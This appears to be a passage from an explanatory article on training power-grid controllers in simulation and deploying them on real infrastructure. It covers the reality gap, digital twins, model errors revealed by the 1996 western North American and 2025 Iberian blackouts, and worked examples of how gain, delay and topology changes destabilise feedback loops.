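# Moving learned controllers from simulation to critical infrastructure: the reality gap, digital twins and proof of safety

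## What does it mean to train a controller in simulation and run it on real infrastructure?

Sim-to-real transfer means training a controller in simulation and then running it on physical equipment. Much of the work on it comes from robotics, but researchers and operators also apply it to critical infrastructure, mainly power grids but also hydropower plants, data-centre cooling, water networks and industrial plants. A controller can make any number of mistakes in simulation without doing harm, while a mistake on a live grid can damage equipment or cut off customers. However, no simulator matches the real system exactly, so a controller that does well in simulation may do worse on the equipment. Engineers call this difference the reality gap, or the sim-to-real gap.

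### A control loop on a feeder

Every controller of this kind repeatedly measures the system, computes an action and carries it out. For example, a controller on a distribution feeder, the line that carries electricity from a substation to the surrounding streets and businesses, has to keep the voltage at every point on the line between 0.95 and 1.05 "per unit", or 95% to 105% of the nominal value. In the United States these limits come from the standard ANSI C84.1. For a 120-volt household supply they are 114 and 126 volts, according to Narang, Mahmud and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Issues Related to IEEE Std 1547-2018 Requirements*. The standard allows voltages outside that range only infrequently, and only between 110 and 127 volts.

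Voltage normally falls with distance from the substation because some of it is lost in the wires. Rooftop solar panels counteract this drop and can push the voltage above its value at the substation. The controller can correct low or high voltage with several devices. A tap-changing transformer alters its winding ratio in steps. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) models one with a range of ±10%, in 32 steps of 0.00625 per unit. Capacitor banks switch on or off. Inverters, the power electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, can shift the timing of their current relative to the voltage. This produces or absorbs reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering net energy but raises or lowers the voltage.

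An engineer can write the rule for such a controller by hand ("if the voltage here drops below 0.96, raise the tap one step"), but a learned controller gets its rule from training.

### Learning by trial and error

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. At each step the controller receives the *state* of the system, applies an *action* and gets back a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps states to actions. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

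$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) apply these terms to a simulated feeder with 13 nodes. The state contains the voltages, the capacitor positions, the batteries' charge and output, and the current load and sunshine. The action sets the capacitors and the batteries' real and reactive power. The reward consists of deductions for energy lost in the wires, capacitor switching and hard use of the batteries. A penalty separate from the reward covers voltage, and its weight grows during training for as long as violations persist. Over 50 simulated test episodes of 24 intervals each, a standard algorithm left 2.8% of the voltages outside the band. The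 full method, which also used a scripted stand-in for a human operator to correct bad actions during training, left none.

The choice of reward matters because training optimises only what the reward measures. Using *PowerZooJax*, a set of simulated grid tasks, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to schedule 54 generators with operating cost as the only score. The policy ran the simulated system for £1.58 million a day but overloaded power lines in 36% of evaluations. Adding penalties for violations cut the overloads to 6% but raised the cost to £3.50 million a day.

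Reinforcement learning also needs a very large number of steps. Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after action *a* in state *s*, and correct it a little after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action. The step size α has to be small, since any single outcome is noisy, and the states include every combination of load, weather and device position. Pan and colleagues gave one of their feeder tasks a training budget of 3 million steps, each standing for half an hour of operation. On a single live feeder that would take about 171 years. Their simulator, running on one graphics processor, got through it in 32 seconds. (The budget was their choice, and a more economical algorithm might need less. It would have to need several hundred times less to fit into a few months.)

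Training on a real network is also risky, because a learning controller must try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. On a feeder, some of those actions will push customers' voltages out of range. Chen, Qu and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems* that grid operators generally do not allow poorly trained policies onto real networks. A new controller could instead learn from the existing controller's operating records, without experiments. But those records hold only the actions the existing controller took, so they include few of the alternatives that training would need to compare. Controllers are therefore trained mainly in simulation.

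### The grid around the feeder

Two quantities show whether an alternating-current grid is healthy: voltage and frequency. Voltage varies by location, and can be too low at one end of a street and too high at the other. Frequency (60 hertz in North America, 50 in most other places) is nearly the same across a whole interconnected grid, and it falls when consumption exceeds generation. The heavy spinning generators in conventional power stations slow that fall because their stored energy makes up the shortfall for a few seconds.

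Solar plants, most modern wind turbines and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, so engineers call them inverter-based resources. Physical processes such as the motion of a rotor largely determine how a conventional generator reacts to a disturbance. An inverter's reaction depends mainly on its control software, as *Revisiting Power Systems Time-domain Simulation Methods and Models* explains (Lara, Henriquez-Auba and colleagues, 2023). Two inverters with identical ratings can therefore behave quite differently.

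Protection relays operate independently of the voltage controller. A relay measures current and voltage at one place and opens a circuit breaker when the readings look like a fault, typically within a fraction of a second. A bad control action can therefore disconnect a line, even if the controller would have corrected itself a minute later.

The control room works more slowly. Measurements arrive every few seconds, some of them late, missing or wrong. A program called a state estimator then looks for the set of voltages *x* that best fits all the readings together:

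$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Each *z* is a reading, σ is its expected error, and *h(x)* is the reading a network model predicts for the voltages *x*. So even the operators' estimate of the grid's current state depends on a model, including a record of which lines and breakers are connected (the grid's topology). Transmission networks have enough sensors for this to work well, but distribution feeders often have few beyond the substation. A controller on a real feeder usually has to act on partial observations, while Akter and Nazaripouya's simulated controller receives the voltage of every phase at every node.

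### What a simulator computes

The simplest grid simulator solves a *power flow*. It takes the power that each customer draws and each generator supplies, and finds the voltages at which the books balance everywhere. For one stretch of line from node *i* to node *j*, Akter and Nazaripouya write the relation as

$$V_j^2 = V_i^2 - 2(Rp + Xq) + (R^2 + X^2)\,\ell$$

where *p* and *q* are the real and reactive power entering the line, *R* and *X* are its resistance and reactance, and ℓ is the square of the current. A solver adds up the loads from the far end back to the substation, works outward again to update the voltages, and repeats until they stop changing.

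Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *R* and *X* are both 0.04 per unit and the substation voltage is 1.0. If real power of 1.0 and reactive power of 0.5 enter the line, the voltage at the far end is 0.940, which is too low. If an inverter at the far end supplies the reactive power, so that none travels down the line, the voltage rises to 0.961. On a sunny afternoon, with 1.3 of real power flowing back towards the substation, the voltage reaches 1.053, which is too high.

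A power flow has no clock in it. It describes the settled condition after each change, and a simulated day is a string of such snapshots. To follow what happens in between, a simulator needs differential equations. Lara and colleagues write the general form as two coupled sets:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x, y, \eta, t), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = G(x, y, \psi, t)$$

The first set describes the devices (generators, inverters, loads) and the second the wires between them, with η and ψ as their parameters. An *electromagnetic transient* model solves both sets of equations, and captures switching inside converters and surges along lines. A *phasor* model keeps the device equations but treats the wires as settling instantly after every change, which suits slower behaviour such as the swing of grid frequency after a power station trips.

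| Time scale | What happens on the grid | Simplest adequate model |
|---|---|---|
| Microseconds to milliseconds | Inverters switch; surges travel along lines | Electromagnetic |
| Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Relays trip breakers; fast inverter controls react | Electromagnetic, sometimes phasor |
| Seconds to minutes | Generators arrest and then restore frequency | Phasor |
| Tens of minutes to a day | Operators reschedule generation; taps and capacitors move | Power flow |

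The boundaries between these rows are less firm than the table suggests, because inverter controls act across several of them at once. Lara and colleagues noted in 2023 that no accepted guidance said how much detail a model of an inverter-dominated grid requires. An IEEE standard does give such guidance for conventional generators. The electromagnetic model could be used for everything, but it is slow to run. *Zero-inertia Systems* (2020) treats this slowness as a problem even for operators' ordinary security studies, and looks for conditions under which a phasor model is adequate. Training needs millions of steps, so the pressure to use simple models is even stronger. The two feeder controllers described above both trained on power flows, so they could not have encountered an oscillation between two inverters during training.

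### The reality gap, defined

Suppose training has produced a policy π. Its *value* on a system M, written V with π above and M below, is the total reward it can expect there over one run of fixed length. Write M\* for the real system, and V\* for the value that the best possible policy would achieve on it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, define the gap as

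$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{M^*} - V^{\pi}_{M^*}$$

with both values taken from the same starting state. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, use the same formula. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, turn it round for systems that score costs instead of rewards, and apply it where the controller receives only noisy measurements of a hidden state.

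Chen and Hu's formula does not include the simulator. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the gap as the policy's score in the simulator minus its score on the real system. Suppose the feeder controller gets one point for each hour of the day in which every voltage stays in the band. It scores 24 in simulation and 20 on the real feeder, where even a perfect controller would score only 23 because there is one hour when no controller can keep every voltage in the band. The gap is 3 by Chen and Hu's formula and 4 by the survey's. For a poor policy that scores 15 in both places, the gap is 8 by Chen and Hu's formula and zero by the survey's.

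The survey's definition measures how much a policy's score drops between the simulator and real equipment, so a policy that was poor to begin with may show no drop. The formula with V\* measures how far the policy falls short of the best possible controller on the real system, regardless of its simulated score. This is a better guide to how good the policy is on that system, but it is harder to measure because nobody knows the best achievable score on a live feeder. A field trial can report the drop from simulator to equipment, or a comparison with the previous controller. Beating that controller helps the operator, but the policy may still fall well short of the best achievable score. Because value is an average, a rare blackout may hardly change it unless the reward penalizes blackouts very heavily.

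A gap can arise when the simulator has the wrong values for a line. Suppose the line in the earlier example has a true resistance and reactance of 0.055, not the 0.04 used in the simulator. Utilities' network models do contain errors of this general kind. The inverter action that gave a voltage of 0.961 in simulation now gives 0.947, just outside the band. The loop measures again a moment later, so the controller can correct the shortfall, but whether it does depends a good deal on whether similar readings came up in training.

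### Models, shadows and twins

Researchers can use a generic test feeder, but before switching on a controller, an operator would want to try it on a model of the particular feeder it will control, in that feeder's present condition. Such a model is called a *digital twin*. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, trace the idea to the "living models" of NASA's Apollo programme, simulators that took in data from a spacecraft to assess its health. Michael Grieves proposed a similar mirroring of manufactured products in the early 2000s. A 2010 NASA technology roadmap introduced the name and formally defined a digital twin as a simulation of an individual vehicle, using data from its sensors and maintenance history.

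A widely used classification by Werner Kritzinger and colleagues sorts such systems by how data moves. With a *digital model*, people transfer data manually in both directions. For example, an engineer enters the feeder's line data and updates them after construction work. With a *digital shadow*, meter readings and breaker positions arrive automatically, but a person must transfer anything that goes back. A *digital twin* exchanges data automatically in both directions, so it can also send commands to the equipment, such as new inverter settings.

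Many products sold as twins do not meet that definition. Liu and David observe that people often call shadows twins, and that the word now covers all three. The definition they quote from the chipmaker NVIDIA does not include a live data feed. Under their stricter definition, monitoring software is not a twin because it controls nothing, and an ordinary feedback controller is not one because it has no model that mirrors the system it acts on. The voltage controller on the feeder would therefore not count as a twin, however well it worked.

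For testing a controller before deployment, the data coming into the model matter more than the commands going out. A shadow with current loads and breaker positions can serve as the test bench, and much of the engineering literature would call it a twin anyway. But data flow in either direction does not make the model accurate. A live feed can keep every reading current while the model still has the wrong resistance for a line. Only model validation, which compares predictions with measurements, would reveal that error.

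## How far do simulations of the grid depart from the grid itself?

Grid engineers relied on simulations long before anyone used them to train controllers. Planners use them to decide how much power a group of lines may carry, and operators use them to check that the grid would survive the loss of any one line or generator. After a major disturbance, engineers can also replay the sequence of events in a model and compare the output with recordings. In several of these comparisons, the output matched the recordings poorly. Learned controllers train on the same kind of model, usually a simpler one, so these errors matter for them too.

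### The blackout of 10 August 1996

On the afternoon of August 10, 1996, the power system of western North America broke into four islands, cutting off 30,390 megawatts (MW) of demand and affecting 7.49 million customers. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reconstructed how the break-up began. They worked at the Bonneville Power Administration, the US federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest. The WSCC was the Western Systems Coordinating Council, through which western utilities coordinated their planning.

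On that hot Saturday, the Northwest was sending a lot of power south to California over alternating-current lines and a direct-current link to Los Angeles. Two 500-kilovolt (kV) lines were already out of service. At 15:42 a third, carrying 1,300 MW, sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power shifted to neighbouring lines, and voltages along the lower Columbia River fell. About five minutes later, a relay failure disconnected another line, and a fifth sagged into a tree. At about the same time, faulty protection began to switch off thirteen generators at the McNary hydropower plant, one after another.

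Power and voltage then started to swing across the region, roughly once every four seconds. At first the swings stayed the same size. To replace McNary's output, automatic controls raised the output of other plants, mostly further up the Columbia, which put still more load on the weakened lines. As voltages sank, the converters of the direct-current link reached their limits and its power began to swing as well. The swings grew until the lines to California disconnected at 15:48:52, 75 seconds after the McNary trips began.

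Engineers describe such a swing by its damping ratio ζ. From one cycle to the next, the size A of the swing changes by the factor

$$\frac{A_{n+1}}{A_n} = \exp\left(\frac{-2\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right)$$

The swing dies away if the damping ratio ζ is positive and grows if it is negative. Just before the break-up, the recordings showed a ζ of −7.62%, so each swing was about 62% larger than the one before.

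Kosterev and colleagues first replayed the event with the standard WSCC database, which combined data from the individual utilities. They took the starting power flows from control-room measurements, so the simulation began from the right state. The simulated grid stayed stable. Its oscillations died away, its voltages did not decay, and the direct-current link carried steady power. The dip in frequency after the McNary trips was only 60% as deep as the recorded one.

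In a discussion printed with the paper, Kip Morison, Solomon Yirga and Prabha Kundur of Powertech Labs put the damping of the standard model at 8.1%, which means that each swing is 40% smaller than the last. This was a reasonable figure for a normal day. Another discussant, John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, listed measurements of the same north-south swing. Its damping was 8.4% at 10:52 on the morning of the blackout, 3.7% four hours later when a line went out, and 3.5% after the fault at 15:42. An engineer who compared the standard model with the grid that morning might well have judged it accurate.

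### Five corrections to the model

The Bonneville team needed five changes to reproduce the event.

1. **The direct-current link.** The database contained a simplified link with one converter at each end. The real link had two at each end, with different controls, and it changed its mode of operation as the voltage fell. The team substituted a detailed model.
2. **Automatic generation control.** This is the slow central control that raises output at selected plants to restore frequency and scheduled flows. Simulations of this type normally leave it out. The team added it at the three plants where it had acted.
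3. **Steam turbines.** In the database, large steam-driven generators raised their output as soon as frequency fell. Many real ones could not, because their boilers may take minutes to respond. With that response removed, simulated and recorded frequency agreed closely.
4. **Voltage control on the lower Columbia.** The team added the plant-level controls at three hydropower stations and the limiters that protect the McNary generators from overload. Two gas-fired plants had been running in a mode that restricted their reactive power. At another plant an operator had intervened and reduced it by hand.
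5. **Customers' loads.** After the first four changes the simulated grid was still better damped than the real one. The database treated demand in the Northwest and Canada as drawing a constant current whatever the voltage. On a hot Saturday, much of it was air conditioners and irrigation pumps, so the team used a mixture of electric motors and other loads.

The corrected model broke up much as the grid had:

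| Stage | Recorded swing | Re-simulated swing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz, damping about 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| After other plants raised output | 0.242 Hz, damping −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, damping −2.62% |
| Just before break-up | 0.217 Hz, damping −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, damping −6.35% |

Even in the last row, where the simulation and the recordings differ most, the simulated swing grows by about 49% per cycle, compared with 62% in the recordings. Most of the five corrections did more than adjust a slightly wrong number. The old model lacked whole mechanisms, including the generation control and the operator's intervention, which could not have been added by tuning its existing parameters.

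### What a fit after the event proves

The match shows that the corrected model has mechanisms sufficient to produce this break-up, but other mechanisms might have produced it too. The Powertech engineers had obtained growing oscillations without any motors, by making the simulated loads draw constant power. In their analysis, the loads and the generators' voltage controls mattered most, and the direct-current link and the generation control were secondary. Powertech's simulations showed that retuning stabilisers at three plants in Southern California would have stopped the oscillations, while the Bonneville simulations showed that extra capacitors in the Northwest would have prevented the outage.

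Kosterev and colleagues replied that there are several ways to create growing oscillations in a computer program. They objected that Powertech had chosen its loads without regard to what customers were running, and had changed a converter setting from 5 to 9 degrees with no physical reason. A model fitted this way to one condition may not fit others. This is a good argument for the Bonneville version, whose changes mostly correspond to equipment and actions that someone could check. The argument is weaker for the loads, because the Bonneville team estimated the share of motors after seeing that the simulation was still too well damped.

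A harder test would use an event that played no part in the corrections. Hauer asked whether the improved model also reproduced earlier generator trips at Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona. The printed reply gives no result for them. The region's utilities still adopted the changes on an interim basis to set limits on how much power their lines could carry. That was surely better than going back to a model that had failed to reproduce the blackout at all.

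Hauer also wrote that a WSCC working group had reported all of these modelling problems years earlier, except possibly the one with the direct-current link. The authors replied that WSCC had approved the recommendations but nobody had carried them out.

### Plants whose settings do not match their models

Software largely determines how an inverter-based resource behaves, so a model of one can be only as accurate as the record of its settings. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2025), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, checked some of these records. It had already analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which solar, wind or battery plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. Disturbances between 2020 and 2024 accounted for about 10,000 MW of that. The average loss was around 1,500 MW per disturbance,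 comparable to losing one or two large power stations. NERC named poor modelling and poor study practices among the contributing causes.

In 2024 it asked plant owners for the settings used in the field and the models they had submitted to planners. For 150 plants, it compared the reported field settings with the owner's simulation file and with the shared model of the whole interconnected grid, which planners build from the owners' submissions.

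| Setting | Owner's file matches the field | Grid-wide model matches the field |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency response switched on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Frequency below which the plant responds | 42% | 35% |
| Frequency above which the plant responds | 40% | 33% |
| Low-voltage ride-through threshold | 38% | 27% |
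| High-voltage ride-through threshold | 52% | 37% |

The models usually show correctly whether a function is switched on but have the wrong values for its settings. The last two rows concern *ride-through*, the mode in which an inverter stays connected during a fault and changes the current it feeds into the grid. If the model enters this mode when the voltage falls below 0.9 per unit, but the real plant does so only below 0.8, a distant fault that pulls the voltage down to 0.85 will change the simulated plant's current but not the real plant's. If dozens of nearby plants have similar errors, a study of that fault could easily be wrong about whether the grid recovers.

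Most of the disagreement exists before the planners receive anything, because the owners' files don't match their plants. More errors enter on the way to the grid-wide model, which agreed with the owners' files only 45% to 70% of the time on the six numerical settings. These percentages don't show how large the mismatches are, and some may be harmless. The "field" values are also owners' reports, a few of which may be wrong. Several major owners told NERC that they had trouble obtaining basic controller settings for their sites, and some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. So few owners replied at first that NERC moved the deadline from September to November 2024.

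Protection settings are another source of error. About two-thirds of the reported settings did not use the inverters' full capability to stay connected through a disturbance. A planner who assumed that plants were set to their hardware limits would therefore expect many of them to stay online when they would in fact disconnect.

### From voluntary advice to binding rules

In May 2025 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, one level above the Level 2 request behind the 150-plant comparison. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025) puts the unexpected loss of output since 2016 at more than 15,000 MW. Existing planning processes had predicted none of the major events, and NERC could not reproduce them afterwards in its own studies. This is worse than in 1996, when engineers eventually got a model to match the recordings.

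The alert asks owners to obtain manufacturers' reports comparing each model with measured responses, and to confirm that the installed equipment matches what the planners studied. Owners should also track firmware, because an update can unintentionally reset a plant's control parameters to factory defaults, and a model that was accurate at commissioning may then become wrong. Planners should check the plants already in operation against their models.

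Recipients had to report on their progress by 18 August 2025, but they face no penalty for leaving the actions undone. NERC had already found that owners were not following its voluntary recommendations. Binding requirements come through a separate process. In Order No. 901 of October 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC in the United States, directed it to write mandatory standards for inverter-based resources. The order covers data sharing, model validation, planning studies and performance, with staged deadlines to November 2026. NERC was still developing standards in response to the order when it issued the alert. One of the standards it revised, MOD-026-2, covers checking the dynamic models of individual plants against evidence of how the equipment behaves.

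A mandatory standard does not guarantee an accurate model. The grid-wide files in the 150-plant comparison reached NERC under an existing standard, MOD-032, which requires companies to supply modelling data, but much of the data did not match the plants. A validation rule could do more if it requires someone to compare the model with measurements and to repeat the comparison after the settings change.

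### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. According to Digital Substation, the lost load was 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, slightly more in total than the loss of 1996. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, summarises the findings in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The panel attributed the collapse to many interacting factors, chiefly a rapid rise in voltage that made generators disconnect in a cascade.

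Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, points out that, according to the final report, all the analyses made before the collapse showed the system meeting the required security criteria. The company is an interested party and offers this in defence of its conduct. But the finding is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to rely on a grid model, because the grid collapsed after approved calculations had shown that it met the criteria.

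Part of the explanation is that Red Eléctrica's daily studies always assumed that every generator would meet its legal obligations, including the obligation to absorb reactive power to hold the voltage down (Red Eléctrica, 2025). According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found that several large conventional generators reached the required reactive output less than 75% of the time, and that some seemed to be running on manufacturers' default settings. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) notes that the panel found similar mismatches in the Spanish system before the day of the blackout.

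The rules themselves also left something out. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, explains that the requirements for conventional generators did not specify how fast or in what manner their reactive output should respond. Spain's renewable plants, meanwhile, ran at a *fixed power factor*, meaning that their reactive power Q stayed in proportion to their real power P regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, write this as

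$$\Delta Q = \pm\kappa\,\Delta P, \qquad \kappa = \tan(\arccos \mathrm{pf})$$

where pf is the power factor and the sign depends on whether the plant supplies or absorbs reactive power. At a power factor of 0.98, κ is about 0.203. In the minute before the collapse, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. At that power factor they would also have stopped absorbing about 100 megavars of reactive power, and this pushed up a voltage that was already rising.

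Protection equipment then disconnected a transformer near Granada. Plants had been supplying 355 MW through it and absorbing 165 megavars. The voltage on the 400 kV network was 417.9 kV, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV, but protection relays can measure the voltage elsewhere, such as on the lower-voltage side of a transformer, where it may be relatively higher. With the Granada plants gone, voltage rose further. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, then 928 MW within about two seconds, and the peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe.

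Two common simplifications in operators' routine checks would have hidden this sequence. The checks test the grid against a list of single failures, whereas Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections. They also calculate settled voltages on the transmission network and leave out the thresholds of relays inside the plants, as Albustami and Taha observe. A full dynamic simulation can include the relays, but only if someone has entered their correct settings, and the panel found that many settings diverged from the requirements. Albustami and Taha propose a faster method that calculates the voltage at each relay and predicts which will trip next. On four benchmark grids and a 2,000-node system built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' reaction time. Because these grids were simulated, the researchers could look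 up the relay settings or limit them to a known range, whereas an operator in Spain would first have had to collect them.

The panel also used simulation to examine what would have prevented the blackout. Power Magazine reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade in the panel's simulations. More inertia, the stored energy of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the peninsula in step with the rest of Europe, according to the final report as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Like the 1996 reconstruction, these results are informative but depend on a model assembled after the event, in this case an incomplete one. An expert at Science Media Centre España noted that the panel could not obtain trip data for some generators, whose owners said they did not record such events. The panel's recommendations include sharing dynamic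 grid models across Europe and saving a common snapshot of the grid model immediately after any major event.

### Below the substation

Records are poorer closer to the customer. In the last minute before the Iberian cascade, net demand on the distribution networks rose by about 317 MW. The panel attributed part of this to small rooftop solar systems switching off automatically at high voltage. Neither the transmission operator nor the local network companies could see most of these systems, so the evidence came from two inverter manufacturers. Enlit reports that the panel was unable to investigate in depth. Red Eléctrica also lacked the information to judge whether the emergency disconnection of customers had worked properly on the distribution networks.

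A model of a single street needs still more detail, including the type and length of each cable, the positions of the switches, and which of the three phases of the supply each house connects to. Utilities usually take these details from mapping databases that they built for locating and maintaining equipment. A crew that moves a house to another phase during a repair may not record the change, and the error can stay in the database for years because it causes no visible problem. Smart meter data can expose the error. If a house recorded on one phase has voltages that rise and fall with those of the houses on another, the record is probably wrong. Cable data are harder to check this way, because an error in a cable's resistance per metre and an error in its length can produce the same voltage drop.

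## Why can a controller that works in simulation fail on the real system?

Feedback compensates for many of a simulator's errors, because a voltage controller's next correction can remove whatever deviation the last one left. But if the modelling error is large enough, or the real system has a delay that the simulator lacks, each correction moves the voltage further from its target. The size of a modelling error is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm it will do.

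*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) traces robots' failures to differences between simulation and reality in dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. These differences never disappear entirely, but they do little harm if the policy tolerates them. Power grids have all of these problems, and their topology also changes whenever someone opens a breaker.

### Wrong dynamics

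Consider an inverter that corrects the voltage at the end of a feeder once per step. Let *x* be the voltage error, meaning the distance from the nominal 1.0 per unit. In the simulator, training has found the gain that removes the whole error in one step. The real voltage may respond more or less strongly to reactive power than the simulated one, and the error then follows

$$x(k+1) = (1-a)\,x(k)$$

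where *a* is the real sensitivity divided by the simulated sensitivity. Here is what happens to a voltage that starts 0.04 above nominal, inside the 5% band:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 (perfect model) | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* = 1.5 | 0.040 | −0.020 | 0.010 | −0.005 | 0.003 |
| *a* = 2.2 | 0.040 | −0.048 | 0.058 | −0.069 | 0.083 |

At *a* = 1.5, each correction overshoots by half, and the oscillation dies out within a few steps. At *a* = 2.2, the error grows by 20% each time, so the controller pushes a voltage that was within limits outside them on the second step. If *a* is below 1, the correction is only slower. This loop would work tolerably with a model that was wrong by 50%, but fail completely once *a* passed 2.

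The same limit appears in work on full feeders. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, describe the voltage deviations *v* at all the nodes by

$$v(t+1) = v(t) - X\,u(v(t))$$

where *u* is the controllers' response and the matrix *X* holds the sensitivities. They proved that voltages near nominal settle if each controller's response rises with voltage, and rises less steeply than a limit that depends on *X*. For a single inverter the limit is 2/*X*, which is the condition *a* < 2 in other terms. In their simulations, neural networks built to respect the limits did better than networks trained without them. Most earlier work, they note, had checked stability only by running simulations. The limits still depend on *X*, so if they come from a network model that understates the real sensitivities, they will be too generous.

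### Delays and dead bands

Now give the same inverter one step of delay, so that each correction responds to the previous measurement:

$$x(k+1) = x(k) - a\,x(k-1)$$

Even with a perfect model (*a* = 1), a voltage that starts 0.04 too high has errors of 0.04, 0.04, 0, −0.04, −0.04, 0, and repeats this cycle forever. When *a* is above 1, the oscillation grows by a factor of √*a* per step. At *a* = 1.1, each cycle is about a third larger than the last. At *a* = 1.5, which was harmless without the delay, the error reaches −0.08 by step 3 and 0.145 by step 6.

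A lower gain would prevent this. With half the gain, the delayed loop stays stable until the real grid is twice as sensitive as the simulated one. But training in a simulator without the delay favors the full gain, because removing the whole error in one step scores best there. The gain that is optimal in simulation is therefore exactly the one at which a one-step delay causes endless oscillation.

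A *dead band* is a range of small errors to which a device does not respond. Engineers often add one deliberately. A tap changer with steps of 0.00625 cannot correct an error of 0.003, since one step down changes the error to −0.00325 and one step back up restores it. Without a dead band, the tap changer could keep switching between the two positions and wear out its contacts. Training on a simulated transformer that adjusts smoothly does not teach a policy to leave such small errors alone.

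Inverters may also have dead bands, and every inverter has a maximum reactive output. The usual voltage-response curve, from the standard IEEE 1547-2018, allows for both. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (Russell, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) leaves both out of its design model to simplify the analysis, and acknowledges that the maximum may matter on many real grids. Once an inverter reaches its maximum, a command for more reactive power has no effect. A policy that never encountered this limit in training may keep sending that command when it should be using another device.

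### Noisy, late and missing measurements

Suppose the meter at the end of the feeder loses its connection and the control system keeps the last reading, 0.04 above nominal. The controller from the first example then lowers the voltage by 0.04 at every step. After three steps the real voltage is 0.08 below nominal, but the reading is still 0.04 above.

Ordinary measurement noise does less damage, but a high gain passes more of it into the voltage. At *a* = 1, the voltage error after each step equals the meter's error with the sign reversed. Halving the gain would reduce the typical voltage error to about 58% of the meter's, if the meter's errors are independent from one step to the next. Tuning the controller in a simulator with perfect meters again favours the higher gain, which is more fragile.

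Fonseca, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data*, found missing readings, communication dropouts and mismatched timestamps when they collected data from four homes with solar panels, batteries and car chargers. They report that such faults are common, whereas most reinforcement learning research assumes clean, synchronised data. People also introduce errors, as when a car owner enters a departure time of 8 a.m. but leaves at another time. The researchers trained their controllers on the data as collected and report a 9% cut in daily peak demand. That result comes from simulations using the recorded data, so it doesn't show how the controllers would cope if a live connection failed.

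Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, concludes from work on particle accelerators and related systems that learned policies trained over varied conditions degrade more gracefully than classical controllers when equipment fails or measurements become corrupted. However, the training has to include such failures and corrupted measurements.

### Changed topology and slow drift

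Two identical parallel lines have half the reactance of one. If one of them trips or a crew takes it out for maintenance, the reactance of the connection doubles, and the sensitivity of the voltage beyond it to reactive power roughly doubles too. Even a controller with a perfect model of the original grid now has *a* = 2, so an error of 0.04 alternates between −0.04 and 0.04 without shrinking.

Other changes take years. Ten inverters on one street might all correct the same voltage, each contributing 0.1 to a combined *a* of 1. As more households buy solar panels with inverters that have the same settings, each new inverter adds 0.1, and *a* passes 2 with the twenty-first, even though every inverter still behaves as it did in its manufacturer's tests.

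*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes similar drift in factories. Boilers and generators lose efficiency, owners add equipment and energy tariffs change. After each change, engineers may have to adjust the simulator and retrain the policy, which usually includes searching again for good training settings.

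### Controllers that the simulator left out

In the street example, a simulation of one inverter would show nothing wrong. Russell and colleagues provide data for checking this on a real feeder. Their inverters work slightly differently from the one above. Each sets its output afresh from the latest voltage instead of adjusting its previous output, so a single inverter becomes unstable at a loop gain of 1 and not 2. For several inverters the condition is

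$$\rho(J_q K) < 1$$

where *J*<sub>q</sub> holds the sensitivities, *K* the inverters' slopes, and ρ is the largest factor by which any pattern of voltage errors changes per step.

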